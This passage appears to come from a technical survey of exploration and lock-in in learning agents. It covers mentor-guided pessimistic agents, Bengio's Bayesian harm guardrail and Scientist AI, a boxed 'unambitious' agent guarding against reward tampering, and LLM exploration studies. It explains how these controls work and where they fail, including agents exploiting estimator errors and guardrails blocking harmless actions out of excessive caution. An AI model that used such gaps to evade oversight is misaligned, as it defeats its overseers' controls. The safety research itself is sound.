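*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what happens to an agent that must learn to act optimally in every environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability one to the best value achievable from its current position. Weak optimality requires this only on average over time.

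The theorem assumes that in the true environment no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the "No Heaven" assumption). Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly optimal agent either causes the event or stops getting recognisable opportunities that carry at least some fixed probability of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer harm itself would have lost much of its power to act. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, which they say include Thompson sampling.

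The proof reverses the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent had tried some course of action only finitely often. Some computable environment has matched the true one so far but gives maximal reward forever after the next attempt. The agent has to be optimal there too, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every failure. If each attempt carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, 5,000 attempts bring the total risk to 99.3%.

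The theorem gives no timescale, and it requires the agent to treat every computable environment as possible. An assistant that considers only H1 and H2 has no reason to keep testing for heaven. A Bayes-optimal agent may also stop testing, like the planner that gives up on detailed reports after a few dislikes. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable.

### Asking a mentor

Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves, and it handed over control in about 7% of steps. However, Mentee can still walk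 into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that remaining risk. At each step, their agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the posterior. It then plans for the worst model in this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$:

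$$\pi^\beta \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu(\pi),$$

where $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. The draw works as in Thompson sampling, but it determines only who acts.

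After one disliked detailed report, the assistant gives H1 a probability of 12.5%. With $\beta = 95\%$, both hypotheses are in the set, so a detailed report has a worst-case value of 0.3 and the assistant writes brief ones. Suppose the assistant draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2 and knows that its mentor always writes detailed reports. Under H1 the mentor would earn 0.9 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.3, and the margin is below 0.3 with probability 15%. The assistant therefore asks the mentor with probability $0.125 \times 0.15$, or about once in 53 reports. If the user likes the mentor's first five reports, H1 rises above 95% and the assistant starts writing detailed reports itself. Reaching that point takes about 100 reports on average.

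Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true environment and the true mentor policy are among the agent's hypotheses, the agent's long-run value is at least the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to take the more rewarding one more than half the time. But if the assistant's mentor also writes only brief reports, both hypotheses predict 60% satisfaction under the mentor, so the assistant never asks and stays locked in, as its mentor is.

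The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For an event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent never causes its first occurrence is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant $c_E$ is the relative weight of a twin environment, identical until $E$ happens and paying nothing afterwards. As with the dogmatic prior, the data can't rule out the twin, so if $\beta$ is high enough, it stays in the set, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. Here the construction protects the agent instead of trapping it, and nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. The proof requires real rewards to stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent runs out of acceptable actions only finitely often.

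The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu) = 2^{-20}$ and $c_E = 1\%$, a 99% guarantee lets the agent ignore only about one ten-billionth of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a better-informed prior. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to one half, $\beta = 99.995\%$ would be enough. The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's own actions, so the mentor has to be someone who wouldn't cause the disaster.

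In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show that asking for help can't work without some such assumptions. In their setting, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, the regret and the rate of asking can both approach zero.

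Sublinear regret isn't enough here. If the risk of catastrophe in round $t$ is $0.1/\sqrt t$, the average risk per round goes to zero, but the probability of surviving 10,000 rounds is only about two in a billion. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims for total regret that shrinks towards zero.

### Blocking actions that might be harmful

An agent without a mentor can at least refuse actions that a plausible hypothesis predicts to be harmful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound for this. Number the hypotheses from most to least probable, with posterior probabilities $P_1 \ge P_2 \ge \dots$ The plausible set contains hypothesis $n$ if

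$$P_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P_m.$$

If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by any hypothesis in the plausible set, at any step or for any action. The supermartingale guarantee keeps the true hypothesis's posterior above $\alpha$, and the sum is at most one, so the true hypothesis is always in the set. The bound doesn't require exploration, and it holds even when the agent's own choices produce the data.

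Suppose the assistant proposes to send a report straight to the user's clients. Three hypotheses, with posterior probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1%, put the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, 2% and 60%:

| Basis for the decision | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.1% |
| Posterior average | 0.8% |
| Plausible set with $\alpha = 0.02$ | 2% |
| Plausible set with $\alpha = 0.005$ | 60% |

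With a limit of 5%, the guardrail blocks the action only in the last row. If the third hypothesis is false, the guardrail locks the assistant into wrongly treating the action as dangerous, much as a fixed minimum on its risk estimates would. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

Their experiment shows how large the problem can be. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely reward rules, so a 95% guarantee would need $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near one, the guardrail rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as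 the posterior average, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions. Even a guardrail given the true risks failed often when it allowed up to 10% per step, since 25 steps at 10% would give a 93% chance of an explosion.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes this idea in a larger proposal called Scientist AI. The proposal centers on a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. One use of this system is to check the actions of AI agents. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, explains that developers never train the predictor to act in the world. The predictor therefore doesn't run experiments, so evidence against a false fear has to come from elsewhere.

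*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), a formal safety case from a team led by Bengio, describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with staying silent. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by 2.3, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases them by 0.4, so a limit of 1 would block the first and allow the second. The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded use raises the log-odds of harm beyond a chosen limit. They use silence as the baseline, and the team acknowledges that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

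In his introduction to a 2026 interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics respond that the method would be less sound in practice than in theory and may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one of several components, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

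### One model under supervision

With $\beta$ close to zero, Cohen and Hutter's agent would act on its most probable model alone. It would lose its safety guarantee but still do at least as well as its mentor in the long run. A single model can therefore be enough for good performance if someone supervises the exploration.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had already built an agent on this principle. At the start of each episode, the agent picks the most probable world model $\hat\nu$ and follows the policy $\pi^*$ that would earn the most reward in that episode if $\hat\nu$ were true. In some episodes, a human mentor with policy $\pi^h$ chooses all the actions instead. The probability of such an episode is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of one.

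If the true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses, the most probable model eventually predicts correctly under both policies. This gives

$$V_\mu(\pi^*) \approx V_{\hat\nu}(\pi^*) \ge V_{\hat\nu}(\pi^h) \approx V_\mu(\pi^h),$$

so the agent earns at least as much as the mentor in the limit. An unsupervised agent gets only the first step, from closed-loop identification. The mentor's episodes supply the last one, which rules out any decoy that earns less than the mentor.

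The agent still needs its full posterior to decide when to hand over control. An agent certain of one model would expect to learn nothing and would never ask. If the assistant gives H1 a 12.5% probability and the mentor writes detailed reports, it expects to gain 0.086 nats from each. With a constant of proportionality of 1, it hands over about one report in twelve. H1 becomes the most probable hypothesis after two satisfied reactions to the mentor's reports, which takes about 18 reports on average. A fixed schedule in which the mentor writes the report at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ would also work for this assistant, but in more general environments such a schedule can miss effects that appear more and more rarely.

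The expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is finite, but its bound is inversely proportional to the product of the prior weights of the true environment and the true mentor policy. If each weight is $2^{-20}$, this contributes a factor of about a trillion to the bound.

For safety, Cohen and colleagues rely on a sealed room. The agent shares it with a human operator who enters the rewards, and opening the door ends the episode with no further reward, so the agent can't increase the reward it is maximising by influencing the outside world. But a wrong model might predict that the reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains, which someone outside could later change. This model fits the data as well as the true one as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

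The prior therefore penalises models for the memory they use to simulate an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches one as the penalty increases. Choosing a single model helps because an agent that averaged over its posterior would still give the dangerous model some weight. The evidence for the assumption is thin and comes from a public leaderboard, where, among better-performing programs, those for larger environments used more memory. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result and still needs an assumption about memory. No formal guarantee covers the period before the agent has learned enough.

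### Missing hypotheses and approximate posteriors

| | Pessimistic agent | Harm guardrail | Boxed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must be among the hypotheses** | True environment and mentor policy | True environment, including what counts as harm | True environment and mentor policy |
| **Required from the posterior** | The most probable models, up to a share $\beta$ | Every hypothesis above a very low threshold | The most probable model and the expected information gain |
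| **Role of the mentor** | Sets the guaranteed reward and must avoid disasters | None, but data about harm must come from elsewhere | Sets the guaranteed reward |
| **Limit on excessive caution** | At least the mentor's reward in the long run | None | At least the mentor's reward in the long run, but only for tasks inside the room |

Planning for the worst case among an agent's models doesn't protect it from an action that all of them wrongly predict is safe. Carey's robot has this problem, because its hypotheses all contain the same reversed sign. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations of the data, so that no single hypothesis would have to describe the whole world correctly.

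Computing the posterior is just as serious an obstacle. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with very simple model classes, and the boxed agent would have to simulate the entire world many times. The guardrail is especially sensitive to approximation because it depends most on improbable hypotheses. Suppose the only hypothesis that predicts a disaster has a posterior probability of 0.00005. A sample of 1,000 particles from the exact posterior would miss it 95% of the time, and a sample would need about 60,000 particles to include it 95% of the time. Bengio and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn to exploit the remaining errors by proposing actions whose risk the estimator underestimates.

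## Do world-model and language-model agents get stuck in experiments?

World-model agents learn a neural simulator of their environment, and language-model agents work from a text record of their actions and the results. In experiments, both kinds often explore too little, and language models recover poorly from early mistakes. Permanent lock-in is harder to demonstrate because the runs are short and a low score can have several causes.

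### Learning inside a simulator

DreamerV3 and similar agents repeat three steps. First, they act in the real environment and store their observations, actions and rewards in a buffer. Second, they fit the world model to the buffer. This model is a neural network that compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts the next state and reward after an action. Third, they run the current policy inside the world model and improve the policy using only this imagined experience.

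Mete and colleagues compare this loop to certainty equivalence because the agent trains its policy as if the world model were the real environment. The world model is a point estimate because it has only one set of weights, even though it predicts probabilities. DreamerV3 explores a little because a bonus for randomness discourages the policy from settling on one action too early, but Mete and colleagues note that this is often not enough when rewards are rare.

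Researchers have long worried about a different weakness of single models, which is that an agent optimising its policy against one tends to find actions whose rewards the model overestimates. PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) reduced this problem by averaging over many functions that fit the data, and PETS (Chua and colleagues, 2018) used an ensemble of neural networks instead. But lasting mistakes are usually underestimates, and averaging over an ensemble doesn't necessarily correct those, because an agent that maximises the average predicted reward is still greedy.

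### Making the simulator optimistic

To adapt Kumar and Becker's reward-biased estimator to neural networks, Mete and colleagues add this loss to the training of the world model:

$$-\alpha\sum_{\ell} A_\ell \log p(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\;-\;\eta\sum_\ell \mathcal{H}\big(p(\cdot\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\big).$$

The states $s_\ell$ and actions $a_\ell$ come from an imagined run, $p$ is the world model and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of randomness. The advantage $A_\ell$ measures how much better the run turns out after step $\ell$ than the agent expected. Minimising the first term makes better-than-expected outcomes more likely in the world model, and minimising the second keeps the model's predictions varied. The ordinary loss pulls the model back towards the real data. The weight $\alpha$ stays constant at 0.0001, although Kumar and Becker's theory requires it to shrink to zero.

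Kumar and Becker's bonus depends on what the best policy would earn under a model, but this loss depends on what the current policy earns. The loss would therefore make a stuck assistant more optimistic about the brief reports it imagines writing. It would make the assistant more optimistic about detailed reports only if its policy still sometimes chose them in imagination, or if the network generalised from one format to the other.

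The best-known result comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows about two hours of play per game. On its scale, random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. Over ten runs per game, optimism raised DreamerV3's mean score from 97% to 153%. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points gained:

| Game | DreamerV3, mean (median) | Optimistic DreamerV3, mean (median) |
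|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 (8,955) | 16,816 (7,215) |
| Up N Down | 24,954 (14,185) | 91,717 (51,325) |
| Private Eye | 894 (100) | 1,676 (100) |
| Freeway | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

In Krull, the median fell, so a few very good runs must explain the higher mean. The gain in Up N Down is more convincing because the median more than tripled. Across all 26 games, the optimistic agent had a higher mean score in 14 and a lower one in 11. The median of the 26 normalised scores stayed at about 23%.

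STORM, another world-model agent, improved only from 76% to 81%. In simulated control tasks, most scores changed little, but some tasks with rare rewards showed clear gains. For example, in one version of a task where a two-link arm must swing upright, the mean score rose from 8 to 35 out of 1,000.

### Why a higher score is indirect evidence

If optimism helps, the ordinary agent was probably missing useful data, but it might have collected them eventually. In a longer test of 40 million samples, both versions reached the same score in Montezuma's Revenge, though the optimistic one got there sooner. This suggests that the ordinary agent was slow rather than locked in. In Private Eye, the optimistic agent's score was nearly twice as high by the end, so the ordinary agent could have been either slow or locked in.

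The added loss also changes more than exploration. Its entropy term improved results in a separate test, and favouring high rewards may make the simulator more useful for planning even with the same data. To test for lock-in directly, one could take an agent that has stopped improving and record a better player. If the world model predicted well under the agent's own policy but badly on the recording, it would resemble a decoy. If adding the recording to the buffer then let the agent improve again, this would show that the agent had lacked data rather than the ability to learn from them.

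Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, is a good candidate for such a test. Both versions of DreamerV3 always scored zero. If an agent has never received a reward, a model that predicts no reward anywhere would fit its data perfectly. The optimistic loss wouldn't help in that case, because every advantage is zero when the agent expects no reward and imagines none. Optimistic STORM averaged 6.4 with a median of zero, as would happen if one run in five reached about human level and the rest scored zero. Those other runs may never have found a reward.

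Mete and colleagues compared each optimistic agent only with its ordinary version, so their results don't show whether an ensemble of world models would do as well. But optimism increased the training time for one game only from 115 to 138 minutes, whereas an ensemble of five would require training five world models.

### Why a language model might stay wrong

A language-model agent can learn during a task without changing its weights, because it chooses each action based on a prompt that records its earlier actions and their results. It may keep a wrong assumption because it never took an action that would reveal the mistake, because it saw the evidence but failed to update on it, or because it makes too little use of what came earlier in the conversation.

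Each explanation suggests a different experiment. An experimenter can give the agent the missing evidence, compare its updates with those of a statistical rule on the same questions, or repeat earlier information to it. The sycophancy experiment in *Epistemic Traps* had none of these controls.

### Greedy choice among buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on bandit problems described in words. At each of 50 steps, the agent presses one of the coloured buttons in a room and receives a noisy reward. Its prompt lists its earlier choices and rewards.

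When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing among ten buttons, the smallest tried four on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten steps. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 2.5 on average. With twenty buttons, even the largest model tried only nine.

Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button at the start to test whether they could use better evidence. The largest model then did almost as well as UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average reward. So its main problem was too little exploration. Losing track of past results is an unlikely explanation, because the model had to use a similar list of them with or without the forced tries.

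The smallest model also failed to use evidence. Schmied and colleagues gave it histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. After many repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to choose whichever button had the best results so far.

Knowing a good exploration rule didn't solve the problem. When the largest model had to calculate the UCB values itself, it identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even after a correct calculation, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases and chose the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58%. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for this second figure.)

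Short experiments can make greedy choice look better than it is. With twenty buttons, the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB after 50 steps. UCB spends its first twenty steps trying each button once, which leaves little time to benefit from what it learned. Schmied and colleagues therefore attribute this result to the short runs.

Training reduced the greediness. Reinforcement learning increased the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. An extra reward of 1 for trying each new button during training raised the share from 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate 32,000 UCB runs brought its regret close to UCB's. All these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Schmied and colleagues expected the findings to transfer to larger models but didn't test this.

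### Estimating a user's taste in films

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models update from one answer to the next. In one task, a simulated user has a hidden vector of weights for how much each attribute of a film matters to them. The agent asks which of two films the user prefers and reports its estimate of the weights at each turn. The researchers measured the squared distance between this estimate and the true weights.

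They then compare the model's new estimate with the result of a simple statistical rule, which starts from the same old estimate $w_t$ and uses the same question and answer:

$$w' = w_t + \frac{m\,(o - m^\top w_t)}{\|m\|^2 + 1}.$$

The vector $m$ is the difference between the two films' attributes, and $o$ is 1 if the user prefers the first film and −1 if they prefer the second. Suppose the agent gives humour and suspense a weight of 0.5 each, and the first film scores one point higher than the second on humour and one point lower on suspense. If the user prefers the second film, the rule changes the weights to 0.17 and 0.83. Because the model and the rule receive the same answer to the same question, a bad choice of question can't explain the difference between them.

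Zou and colleagues collected over 150,000 such updates from Qwen 2.5 models. When an estimate was already far from the truth, the model's update tended to do worse than the rule, and the gap widened with the distance. They fitted a line to the bottom tenth of the gaps, so roughly nine in ten gaps lie above it. In the steeper of two fits, the line is $0.47d - 1.52$, where $d$ is the squared distance before the update. At $d = 10$, most updates therefore left the model's squared error at least about 3.1 higher than the rule's. The other fit has a slope of only 0.10.

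Their theory explains how such errors could trap an agent. It defines the agent's distance from the truth as the negative log of the probability the agent assigns to the truth. Under exact Bayesian updating, this distance never rises on average. But a single answer can reveal only a limited amount of information. If update errors grow at least in proportion to the distance, they eventually outweigh that information, and the agent on average makes no further progress. Its questions can also become repetitive. Unlike the assistant that writes only brief reports, such an agent may still get useful answers but use them badly.

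However, the statistical rule differs from the exact Bayesian answer because it treats a simple preference as a measure of the preference's strength and adjusts just as readily after many answers as after one. The comparison also can't show whether a language model failed to use the latest answer or lost earlier ones, because the rule needs only the current estimate, while a careful language model would use the whole conversation.

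The model's reported estimate may not determine what it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates passed the accuracy test (a cosine similarity above 0.88) in only 17% of cases, but it recommended the right film 83% of the time in a related task.

### Cutting off stalled conversations

Zou and colleagues also used their theory to improve training. In reinforcement learning, the agent may get a reward only at the end of a conversation. If it asks good questions early and then gets stuck, the long unproductive ending can make the good questions look harmful. Their method, T³, cuts off a training conversation once progress appears to stall. In the film task, it does this after the estimate's similarity to the true weights falls twice in a row.

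They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three standard algorithms. The table gives the percentage of accurate preference estimates and of correct film recommendations:

| Training algorithm | Estimates, ordinary training | Estimates, with T³ | Recommendations, ordinary training | Recommendations, with T³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.0% | 49.0% | 24.3% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 51.7% | 52.3% | 12.0% | 32.7% |
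| GSPO | 59.0% | 62.0% | 14.7% | 55.7% |

Ordinary training made the model's recommendations worse than before training, when it recommended the right film in 27.7% of cases. T³ reversed this decline for all three algorithms and cut the amount of text generated in training by up to 34%.

Some of the benefit may come from shorter conversations. In a task about identifying hidden circuits, PPO reached 62% accuracy with ordinary training, 69% with random cuts and 78% with T³. T³ also did better than random cuts in the preference task, with 49% compared with between 39% and 45%, so the timing of the cuts matters too.

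Outside simulations, trainers don't know a user's true weights. Zou and colleagues therefore tried a version that ends a conversation when the estimate stops moving, and it reached 44% to 51%. But stopping early changes the length and content of the training conversations, so the gains don't show whether poor questions, poor updates or lost context caused the agent to stall.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

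Too little exploration can't explain the results in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), because the model eventually gets all the information it needs, whatever it asks. Laban and Hayashi split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The answer is five hours, but it would be three without the melting.

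The experiment covered 15 models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3; Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro; Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout; and OLMo 2 13B, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Command A. Across six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when the models got it all at once. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, performance was 95% of what it was with the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm.

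In coding and maths conversations, models scored an average of 31 when they first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models guess missing details too early and then rely on their guesses. The comparison alone doesn't prove this, since models may also answer early when a problem is hard for them. But successive answers also became longer, as they would if the models kept their old assumptions and added to them.

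A further experiment with two models on four of the tasks tested whether they had lost earlier context. After the usual conversation, the user repeated every piece in one final message:

| | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then a full recap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. Lost context may explain part of the problem, although the recap also gave the models another attempt. The last message contained all the information, so missing information can't explain the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points. Something in the earlier conversation, which included the models' own answers, made them do worse than they did with a single message.

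Chance also plays a large part. For the same instruction, good and bad runs of a model differed by an average of 50 points. Reducing the randomness of the model's text to a minimum still left a gap of about 30 points. Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new conversation and give all the information again. This is much like restarting EM from a different point, since the model may avoid the early guess that misled it.

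Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance falls but argue that this is because the models misunderstand the user's intent, not because they are incapable of the tasks. A method that addresses this misunderstanding significantly reduced the loss in a range of models. If they are right, the problem is a wrong model of the user, like those that lead robots to misread orders. This explanation is compatible with early guesses, because a language model that expects every user to want an immediate answer will guess any missing details.

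Another test would be to remove the model's earlier answers but keep the user's messages. If performance recovered, the model's reliance on its own guesses would be the main problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studies how a conversation's history causally affects later answers.

### Building exploration into the agent

Instead of hoping that a language model will explore, a developer can make it follow an algorithm that does. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, do this with posterior sampling. They divide the work among three language models:

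- One updates a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is.
- Another uses the text to write down one plausible hypothesis about the environment.
- The third acts as if that hypothesis were true until the end of the episode.

In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the text describes the possible target words, and the agent draws one and plays as if it were correct. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports that this design explores efficiently in Wordle. In simpler environments with a few states, the developer can describe the uncertainty in statistical terms, which encourages the model to keep counts of what happened. These counts are an adequate summary, but a less precise text may omit the true hypothesis, as a list of particles can.

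A good exploration algorithm isn't sufficient on its own, because the quality of the underlying language model also matters. In an environment with random transitions, the design had linear regret with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini its regret was similar to that of ordinary posterior sampling. This comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o updated, sampled or planned badly. Replacing one of the three models at a time could separate these causes. Arumugam and Griffiths point to poor planning in larger random environments, where performance eventually deteriorated.

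Developers can also train language models to update their beliefs more like a Bayesian, as Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*. The title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) hints at a limitation, which is that a model can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a set of beliefs that excludes the truth.

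Better belief updating doesn't produce exploration either, as the myopic Bayesian assistant shows. An evaluation of such training should therefore check the model's beliefs on evidence the experimenter supplies, and then let the model collect its own evidence.
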